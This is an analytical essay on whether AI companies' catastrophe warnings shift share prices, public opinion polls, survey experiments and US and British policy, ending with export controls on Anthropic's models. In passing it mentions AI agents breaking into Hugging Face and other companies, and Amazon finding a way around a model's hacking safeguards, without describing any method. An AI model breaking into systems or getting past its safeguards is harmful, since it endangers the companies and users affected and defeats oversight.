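The evidence that investors expected new regulation is weaker. Alphabet and Meta build frontier models, so costly rules should have hurt them, but shares in their sector rose. Trump also played down the need for government action that weekend. On Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which gave investors little reason to expect strict American rules soon. They might still have sold chipmakers because they thought a government would eventually enforce a slowdown, which would reduce spending.

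Regulation may matter more to share prices when governments act. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorts financial news about AI's dangers into categories such as privacy, misuse and system failures, and tests whether they help explain share returns. The results differ clearly between categories. The peaks in coverage came mainly from policy developments, such as the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments.

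Fear of extinction is the worst explanation for the September pattern. Extinction would make every share worthless, so fearing it is no reason to sell Nvidia and buy Meta. The May 2023 statement on extinction included no call to build more slowly or buy fewer chips, and Nvidia's market value passed $1 trillion for the first time on the day the statement came out.

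## Whether warnings change public opinion

After Amodei published his September essay, pollsters asked Americans whether AI might end humanity, and most said they were worried. But many had already been worried in the spring, which weakens the polls as evidence that the warning changed public opinion.

### What Americans told pollsters in September

The polling company Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after the essay appeared. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the margin of error as 2.2 percentage points. CBS News published its own poll in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) on 18 September, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. On 8 October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving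 too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation.

| Pollster | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | How big is the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Politico | Pause AI development or continue it? | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| CBS News | Should AI development slow down or stop? | Most want to slow it but not stop it |
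| Quinnipiac | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so or not at all 25% |
| Quinnipiac | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Quinnipiac | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot or some 24%, not so much or not at all 74% |
| AP-NORC | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

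Politico's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73% are both headline figures for fear of human extinction, but they measure different things. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially" threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can sensibly be concerned about that, because the loss would be large. Politico asked how big the risk was, which is closer to asking for a probability.

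Far fewer people think extinction is likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% thought so. But in July 2023, 70% of 1,001 voters agreed with the statement on extinction from that May, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). A writer can therefore cite a respectable poll to claim either that a quarter of Americans fear extinction or that nearly three quarters do.

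The answers pollsters offer matter just as much when they ask what to do about AI. Politico offered two options, and more people chose a pause than wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four, including a slowdown, which 47% chose. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Amodei's proposal to slow AI without stopping it is close to the most popular answer, though probably few of the people who chose that answer had read his essay.

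Americans also worry less about AI escaping control, the danger Amodei stressed in September, than about people misusing it. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents harming it. AP-NORC found that roughly eight in ten people wanted the government to put a high priority on protecting workers, about the same share as for keeping AI under human control.

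### Had anything changed since the spring?

A poll taken only after a warning can't show how the warning affected opinion, because there is no earlier result to compare it with. If 73% of people are worried on 30 September, the figure might have been 60%, 73% or 80% in August. To find out whether opinion changed, pollsters have to ask an identically worded question of the same kind of sample before and after the warning.

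Quinnipiac has asked more than once whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm (Quinnipiac University, 2025). By March 2026 the figure had risen to 55%, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). It was 53% in late September, after the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' calls for a slower pace.

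Random variation between samples could produce a two-point difference. If each poll had 1,500 respondents, the margin of error on the change between them would be about 3.6 points, so the true change could have been between a 5.6-point fall and a 1.6-point rise, which makes a large rise unlikely. But the question is about daily life, and a person could become much more afraid of extinction in ten years without expecting AI to do them more harm next week.

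Other questions tell a similar story of worry that was already there.

| Question | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI is moving too fast | 60% (early 2026) | 64% (October 2026) |

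The figures in the second row come from the Pew Research Center (2026). Concern about AI in daily life rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In that time, millions of people started using ChatGPT, and scientists and executives gave their first widely reported warnings of extinction, so nobody can tell from Pew's figures whether the product or the warnings changed people's minds. Concern then stayed level through three more years of warnings, up to June 2026.

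The four-point rise in the last row is even less informative, because it could come entirely from differences in the polls' wording. The earlier figure is from a Fox News poll that Bevan (2026) reported in *To AI or Not To AI?* in February. Fox asked voters about the use of AI, while AP-NORC asked all adults about its development.

Support for regulation also came before the September warnings. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 74% thought the government was not doing enough, up from 69% a year before. Given this earlier support, the 86% support for independent safety standards in September is not surprising.

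YouGov did report a rapid change. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes its poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The two pollsters could both be right, because YouGov asked how serious the risks were, which the warnings address more directly than they do daily life. YouGov also asked within ten days of Amodei's essay, so it may have measured alarm that was fading by the end of the month.

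### The long record on extinction

Since 2023, YouGov has asked people how concerned they are that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In its first poll, of 20,810 adults in April 2023, 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). The statement on extinction, the industry's most famous warning up to then, came out the next month. In November, six months after the statement, YouGov (2023) found that 43% were concerned, so concern was no higher than before it.

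Concern then fell to 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and was almost the same the following March. By June 2025 it was back at 43% (YouGov, 2025). The dip may have happened because Altman and others spoke less about extinction in 2024, but people had also had two years to get used to chatbots, and no single major warning preceded the rise in spring 2025.

By September 2026 opinion had split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives had barely moved, from 45% to 44%. If people were simply responding to warnings from Amodei and Altman, both groups should have become more worried. More likely, liberals came to associate AI with a president they dislike and the billionaires around him. Trump has dismissed the danger, which gives conservatives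 who trust him a reason to discount the warnings.

Even asking the same question the day before and the day after the essay would not isolate its effect, because Coxon's posts and Altman's interview had appeared only days earlier. The news was also full of agents that had broken into real companies, and Quinnipiac introduced its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". A person who became frightened that month may have been responding to the agents rather than to any executive. Researchers can separate the two only if they randomly assign who hears the warning.

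### Experiments with frightening texts

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different text, and compare their answers. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so any difference in answers too large to be chance is due to the texts.

Bender and Hanna, among others, complain that stories about AI causing human extinction distract people from harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi tested this complaint in the largest experiments on such stories, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three experiments between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation,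 or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

The extinction stories modestly raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about as much as if one reader in four had moved up a single step. When the third experiment used a scale from 1 to 10, the effect was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the many hypotheses tested.

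The stories did not reliably make people care less about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points out of 5. The best evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, where readers of extinction stories gave lower ratings, by 0.42 points out of 10, to how much present harms would matter if they happened. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction, so Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with 4,800 new participants. This time the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

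This is good evidence that readers can worry about two things at once, but weaker evidence about institutions, which have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, points out that extinction warnings might shift research funding or regulators' attention even if they distract no individual reader.

Longer texts can have clearer effects. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI as if it were a person changes readers' opinions, and found that it makes little difference. They also gave 100 Americans what they called a "Doomsday" packet, with extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks. After reading it, the 97 who passed a reading test thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence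 that safety tests could make AI safe.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. The answers on society fitted an effect about 147,000 times better than no effect, and those on safety tests about 37 times better. These figures measure the strength of the evidence that opinions moved, but not how far they moved. The evidence was inconclusive for opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI, the central danger in Amodei's essay.

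The loss of confidence in testing should matter to anyone who, like Amodei, warns of catastrophe and wants a law requiring tests. If frightening warnings convince people that tests don't work, they may prefer a ban or give up on regulation. However, Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with those the same readers had given earlier. After 20 minutes of articles about disaster, some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly.

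The same doubt applies to a test at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, then answered counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after, and could match both answers for 89 people. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from wide ranges and the median crossed from one range to the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer.

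Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. If that pattern holds more widely, warnings should have less effect as the public hears more of them, which would fit the flat poll results. But people who choose to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are an unusual audience, and one of the two researchers had written it.

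### Fear and hope

Another experiment compared frightening and hopeful ways of giving the same warning. A master's student at Oxford randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles explaining how AI might lead to catastrophe. One article focused on the danger, one on promising efforts to prevent it, and the third moved from danger to hope.

The frightening article raised people's perception of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk of an existential catastrophe "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The article also increased support for a six-month pause more than the other articles did, but its readers found it less credible, which limited its effect.

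All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The differences between them were too small to be significant, but if anything, the hopeful article did slightly better than the frightening one. People supported regulation more if they were afraid, but also if they thought it would work, and the hopeful article was better at persuading them that it would.

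The student had tested many outcomes without firm predictions and wrote each article for the study, so something other than emotional tone may have made the difference. Still, the result suggests that a warning has to convince people that the danger is real, and then that somebody can do something about it. Amodei's September essay attempts both, while the 2023 statement on extinction attempted only the first.

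All of these researchers measured opinions in a single sitting. An effect of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, measured minutes after reading, could fade within days, or grow if people see hundreds of such stories over a year. The experiments give a fair idea of a single warning's immediate effect on a reader, but very little idea of how years of warnings would change a country's opinion.

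### Why so few people act on the fear

Jain's poll shows how little fear of extinction affects people's priorities. Although 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and put AI among their top two issues, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among all other voters, about 5% put AI in their top two. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but voters who said AI would probably kill everyone were only slightly more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue.

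The simplest explanation is that many respondents did not mean it as seriously as a belief they would act on. They could tell a pollster that the world will end without having to do anything about it. People also have other threats to worry about, and in YouGov's 2023 poll at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned more Americans than AI did.

Campaigners who want to mobilize the public have run into the same problem. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find which were most likely to make someone sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time and chose the most and the least compelling.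 They did this 15 times, so each person saw each message about three times on average.

Of the six themes, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages well, but it can't measure how persuasive each one is. A message about extinction could come last and still persuade many people to sign. The participants also didn't have to sign anything. Because each theme had only three messages, one bad sentence can lower the score of a whole theme. This happened to mental health, which scored much lower because people disliked a line about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made its user doubt reality.

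Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction work poorly. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first reason is the weakest. It relies on terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs. When 21 laboratories tried to reproduce one of the theory's best-known experiments in the Many Labs 4 project, they found no such effect.

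There is more evidence for the third reason. Trippenbach and colleagues found few internet searches for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots. Any parent can imagine that happening, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people tend to draw on films to picture one. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned *Terminator* when the Associated Press asked him about AI, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

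Theusch also gave a more practical reason for doing nothing: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". People can't express their fear of AI by voting if they see no difference between the parties. In the AP-NORC poll, few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, even though 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on it. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight areas of policy, AI regulation had the largest share who thought she would have done about the same, at 24%.

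People can act more easily on a fear of something local, such as a data center, than on a fear of superintelligence, which no council can vote on. Residents can go to a council meeting and help to stop a data center. In the Annenberg survey, 49% of people opposed new data centers in their area and 21% supported them.

Jain and Trippenbach both collected their data before agents broke into Hugging Face and before the September warnings. A real accident might give people the concrete example that Trippenbach and colleagues think the public lacks. They note that the 1983 film *The Day After* helped to mobilize Americans against nuclear weapons, partly because viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima. The Hugging Face break-in seems unlikely to give people a comparable example for AI, because nobody died and most people would not know what Hugging Face is.

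### Does it matter who gives the warning?

None of the experiments above tested whether readers care that a warning comes from a company that sells AI. Older research suggests they would. In a 1978 study, the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had students read a politician's pro-environment speech against a polluting company. Some students learned that he was speaking to environmentalists, others that he was speaking to the company's supporters. Students found him more sincere and were more persuaded when they thought he was addressing the company's supporters, who would not want to hear his message.

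Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two reasons to doubt a speaker. One is reporting bias, where the speaker knows the truth but has a motive to say something else. Speaking against his own interest removes this suspicion. The other is knowledge bias, where the speaker says what he believes but his background has distorted his view. He removes that suspicion by taking a position his background would not predict.

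Critics suspect Amodei of a reporting bias, a knowledge bias, or both. Some accuse him of a reporting bias by calling his warnings marketing, and the share sale strengthened their case. Others think that people in AI companies have talked each other into believing in superintelligence. This is an accusation of knowledge bias, which the share sale does not affect. A former employee such as Coxon has much less of a reporting bias, but spent years among the same people and may share their illusions.

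The effect also depends on surprise. Students who expected the politician to flatter his audience noticed when he didn't. By autumn 2026, Amodei's belief that AI was dangerous was no longer surprising. Jensen Huang would probably change more minds by warning that Nvidia's chips might help cause human extinction than Amodei would with another essay.

The public is divided over whether the warnings are sincere. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful or important. The companies' critics might have expected fewer people to see the warnings as sincere.

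People can believe the warnings are sincere without trusting the leaders of AI companies in general. Quinnipiac found that 74% have little or no trust in those leaders, including 45% who have none at all. If half the public believes the warnings are sincere and only 24% trusts the leaders, then at least 26% believes they are sincere without trusting the leaders. These people may have concluded that the leaders really do think AI might kill everyone and are building it anyway, which would be a good reason not to trust them.

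The distrust has been growing. Quinnipiac found that 47% of Americans in March 2026 thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests, up from 37% in April 2025. Only 5% thought they did. Semafor reports that only 27% of respondents to a July 2026 poll by Bentley University and Gallup trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

AI companies' warnings may still be useful even if people distrust the companies. According to the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, while people who trusted the government or perceived more risk were more inclined to. These correlations don't prove that losing trust makes anyone want regulation. But they suggest that the people most willing to believe Amodei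 may be the least interested in the laws he asks for, and that a warning might win support for those laws partly by making his industry look untrustworthy.

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a national panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025 to compare opinions of scientists in different fields. People thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. But their opinions of AI scientists were much less related to political ideology than their opinions of climate scientists. A professor who warns about AI may therefore start with less goodwill than one who warns about the climate, but is more likely to be heard by both parties.

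Researchers have begun to test whether support for AI regulation depends on who delivers a message about AI. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, designed an experiment within a representative American survey that randomly varied both the message and the messenger, then measured support for regulation. The messages covered racial bias, job automation and the social effects of language models, but did not warn of catastrophe. In another online experiment, about AI's impact on the environment, negative messages increased support for regulation, but it made hardly any difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. Neither messenger makes money from AI, so the result is weak evidence about how people respond to a chief executive who does.

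### An experiment still to run

There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which people read the same warning of catastrophe and only some are told that it comes from an AI company. Such an experiment would not be hard to run, since researchers could give the same text to several random groups and change only the line about its author.

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
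| A | An unrelated text |
| B | The warning, with no author |
| C | The warning, from a professor with no financial interest in AI |
| D | The warning, from a former employee of an AI company |
| E | The warning, from the chief executive of an AI company |
| F | The same as E, with a note that the company is about to sell shares to the public |

The difference between A and B is the effect of the warning. Comparing C with E shows whether it matters that the author runs an AI company, and comparing E with F isolates the effect of the share sale. Group D could have two versions of the former employee, including one who gave up valuable shares to leave. If the theory of costly signals holds for ordinary readers, that version should persuade them more.

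The share sale could make the chief executive more believable to readers who think a warning frightens investors away, and less believable to those who think it advertises a powerful product. If the public contains plenty of both, the two effects could cancel out, making it look as if the share sale didn't matter. So the researchers should ask everyone beforehand whether they expect such warnings to raise or lower a company's share price, and analyse the two groups separately. They should hide this question among others about business.

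Researchers would need a large sample. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved opinion by about 0.28 points out of 5 compared with reading nothing, and changing the author's name will probably have a smaller effect. If the effect is half as large, 0.14 points, and answers have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the researchers would need about 970 people in each group, or 5,800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited almost twice as many, but comparing readers with different expectations about share prices would require more people.

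The researchers could even do it without deceiving anyone, because Altman, a chief executive, Hinton, a former Google employee, and Bengio, a professor, all signed the same sentence about extinction in 2023. They could attribute the sentence to any of the three, describing the signatory without naming him, since people already have opinions about Altman. But 70% of voters agreed with that sentence within two months of its publication, which leaves little room for agreement to rise. A longer warning that several kinds of people were willing to sign would be a better test.

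If researchers asked participants only how worried they are, the study would have the same weakness as the polls. Participants should also estimate the chance of a catastrophe, judge whether the warning's author believes it, and choose between specific laws. The researchers could then offer to send a message to each participant's member of Congress, or let participants give part of their payment to a group that campaigns for or against regulation. They could ask the same questions again a month later.

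## Whether warnings move legislators and governments

The laws Amodei wants depend on a few hundred people in Congress and the White House, so a warning that persuaded them could matter even if it didn't move the public. Officials can respond in four ways. They can pay attention, for instance by holding a hearing, or change their public position. They can pass a law or issue an order that companies have to obey. They can also act against the company that gave the warning. The first two are easy for a politician to do, so they are weak evidence that a law is coming.

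### Experiments and surveys of officials

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, two political scientists tested what makes legislators pay attention to AI. With the help of a nonpartisan think tank, they emailed all roughly 7,300 US state legislators. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the six versions of the email. Some told a story, for example about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others offered expert information and a fact sheet. A control group got only basic facts about the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar.

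*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) found that expert information increased legislators' engagement by 28% compared with a control email, and stories increased it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 10 in 100 legislators had engaged with the control email, about 13 in 100 would have engaged with a story. Legislators responded equally to ethical and economic arguments, and they engaged more if their state had little experience with AI policy. Similarly, newcomers in the Harvard audience changed their minds most.

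The experiment suggests that a vivid story gets a legislator's attention about as well as expertise does. It doesn't show that a company's warning would do the same, because the emails came from a think tank with nothing to sell, and their stories were about wrongful arrests and competition with China, not extinction. The experiment also measured clicks rather than votes, and an aide may have done the clicking.

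Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, looked at who can persuade both parties. They surveyed 129 state legislators, fewer than 2% of those they emailed, and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Early laws won support from both parties partly because legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts, especially academics. Jacobson and colleagues expect technology executives to be more divisive, but this is an assumption of their theory that they did not measure. Bipartisan agreement became harder later, as lobbyists organised and the proposed rules got stricter.

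The share of local US politicians who said they favoured regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. These figures come from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support rose more among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, than among Democrats, from 75% to 84%.

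ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the second took place in May and June 2023, around the time of Altman's first Senate testimony and the statement on extinction. Hatz and colleagues can't separate the effects of these events. The officials also had little at stake, since 57% thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

AI companies often make voluntary promises alongside their warnings, and these promises may make legislation less likely. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials. When companies adopted fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes, all three groups became less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

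If the same is true of AI, Amodei's embedded evaluators would weaken demand for a law most when all his rivals let them in too, as Altman has promised to do. Amodei may avoid this by asking governments to make evaluators compulsory. The effect isn't inevitable either, because companies that adopted practices such as cage-free eggs have sometimes increased public support for laws requiring them.

### Altman's testimony and the British summit

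On 16 May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency to license the most capable models. More than three years later, the United States still had no such agency.

Members of Congress did pay attention. They proposed 181 bills related to AI in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, according to Hatz and colleagues. But none of the AI bills that the Brennan Center for Justice tracked in the 2023–2024 Congress became law, according to Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (2026). The center counted just over 150 bills in those two years, presumably because it used a narrower definition. Altman can't take much credit even for the attention, since legislators had been reading about and using ChatGPT for six months before he testified.

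Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House that July. These may have reduced the pressure for a law, judging by the experiments of Malhotra and colleagues, though Congress was so divided that a law might have failed anyway. In October, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The order was binding, but Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office.

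The British government responded to the same warnings by holding a summit and setting up an institute. In March 2023 it published a white paper that proposed no new AI law. On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and his office said they had discussed "existential threats". Two weeks later he announced an international summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park in November. Britain also created what became the AI Security Institute, whose staff later tested Mythos.

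The executives' warnings probably helped change how Sunak talked about AI, but they were not the only influence. His government had already promised £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, and he wanted Britain to lead the world on AI. At the summit, companies agreed only to voluntary testing. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The institute may have mattered more than a weak law would, because its tests gave other governments evidence about Mythos that did not come from Anthropic.

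### Three states write laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. California's came first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report recommended more disclosure, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, based on that recommendation. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

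Anthropic endorsed SB 53 about three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed certain federal or European safety agreements. The academics seem to have done more than either company to get a law Newsom would sign, which fits what Jacobson and colleagues found about earlier state laws.

SB 53 also required little that the leading companies were not already doing. In 2025 Amodei pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies although no federal law required it, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He was arguing against a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1 that July, but Republican governors and campaigners for children's safety had also opposed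 it, and they had more influence over Republican senators than Amodei did.

In New York, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that the fines in the RAISE Act might hurt smaller companies, though Anthropic took no official position at the time. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law, including the revenue threshold. She signed it in December 2025, the week after Trump ordered his Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the final version.

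Anthropic also supported Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported that it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to pay for an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. The governor signed it three months after the Mythos announcement, but Illinois legislators could also copy from two other states' laws. The three states' disclosure rules are substantially identical, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026).

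Bullock, who researches AI law, thinks these laws are valuable but easy to satisfy on paper. Musk has often warned that superintelligence could end humanity, yet his company xAI complies with California's law by publishing a safety plan that gives little detail about its precautions. In Illinois, the companies will choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being as little trouble as possible, and he doubts that a state government can prevent this.

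The three laws are the best evidence that a company's warnings can contribute to binding action in the United States. But the companies got most of the details they wanted, and SB 1047, the one bill that went well beyond their existing practice, did not become law. It is therefore hard to tell whether legislators were responding to the danger or passing what the industry would accept.

### Mythos and the June executive order

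The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview seems to have moved the American government more than any other company announcement. According to Steidler (2026), in *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, Anthropic brought the model to the Trump administration's attention on 7 April 2026, the day it told the public. Bullock says the administration had until then spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, and had mainly tried to override state safety laws.

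Trump administration officials soon changed their tone. Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government vet new models "just like an FDA drug". The White House drafted an executive order under which developers could give the government early access to their most capable models. Trump pulled the order in May, hours before he was due to sign it. He said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

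He signed a milder version on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told officials to design a voluntary framework and a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be covered by the framework. Their developers could then give the government up to 30 days of access before sharing a model with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. The order also stated that nothing in the section on the framework authorised mandatory licensing.

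*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, attributes the order to Anthropic's development of Mythos. The order's timing and its focus on hacking, the danger Anthropic had warned of, support this. Another possible explanation is that officials who worried more about security had more say. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, was stepping back from daily work on AI, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

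In Congress, one legislator has named Mythos as her reason for acting. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support an AI bill that overrode state laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to support it, and wrote that the announcement of the model's hacking abilities had motivated her, Bullock reports. Politicians don't always give their real reasons. But Trahan had supported stricter oversight before, and overriding state laws was a large concession for her, so she needed some reason to make it in spring 2026.

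Anthropic's words were only part of the reason for this. The company issued its warning and announced a working model at the same time, and the British institute soon confirmed much of what it had said. If Anthropic had released Mythos quietly, officials would have learned about its abilities anyway, perhaps from an attack. Because of the warning, they learned earlier and had time to prepare. The 2023 statement on extinction came with no model that anyone could test, and no federal law followed it.

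### The order that shut down Fable

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, his administration used another law to control who could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards against hacking, and the more capable Mythos 5 to a limited group. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

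Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Sacks, by then out of government, said the method gave users a working cyberweapon and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

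The two sides disagreed about how the company had responded. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had acted with "recklessness", and that its staff had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said the first call had included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026)). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter.

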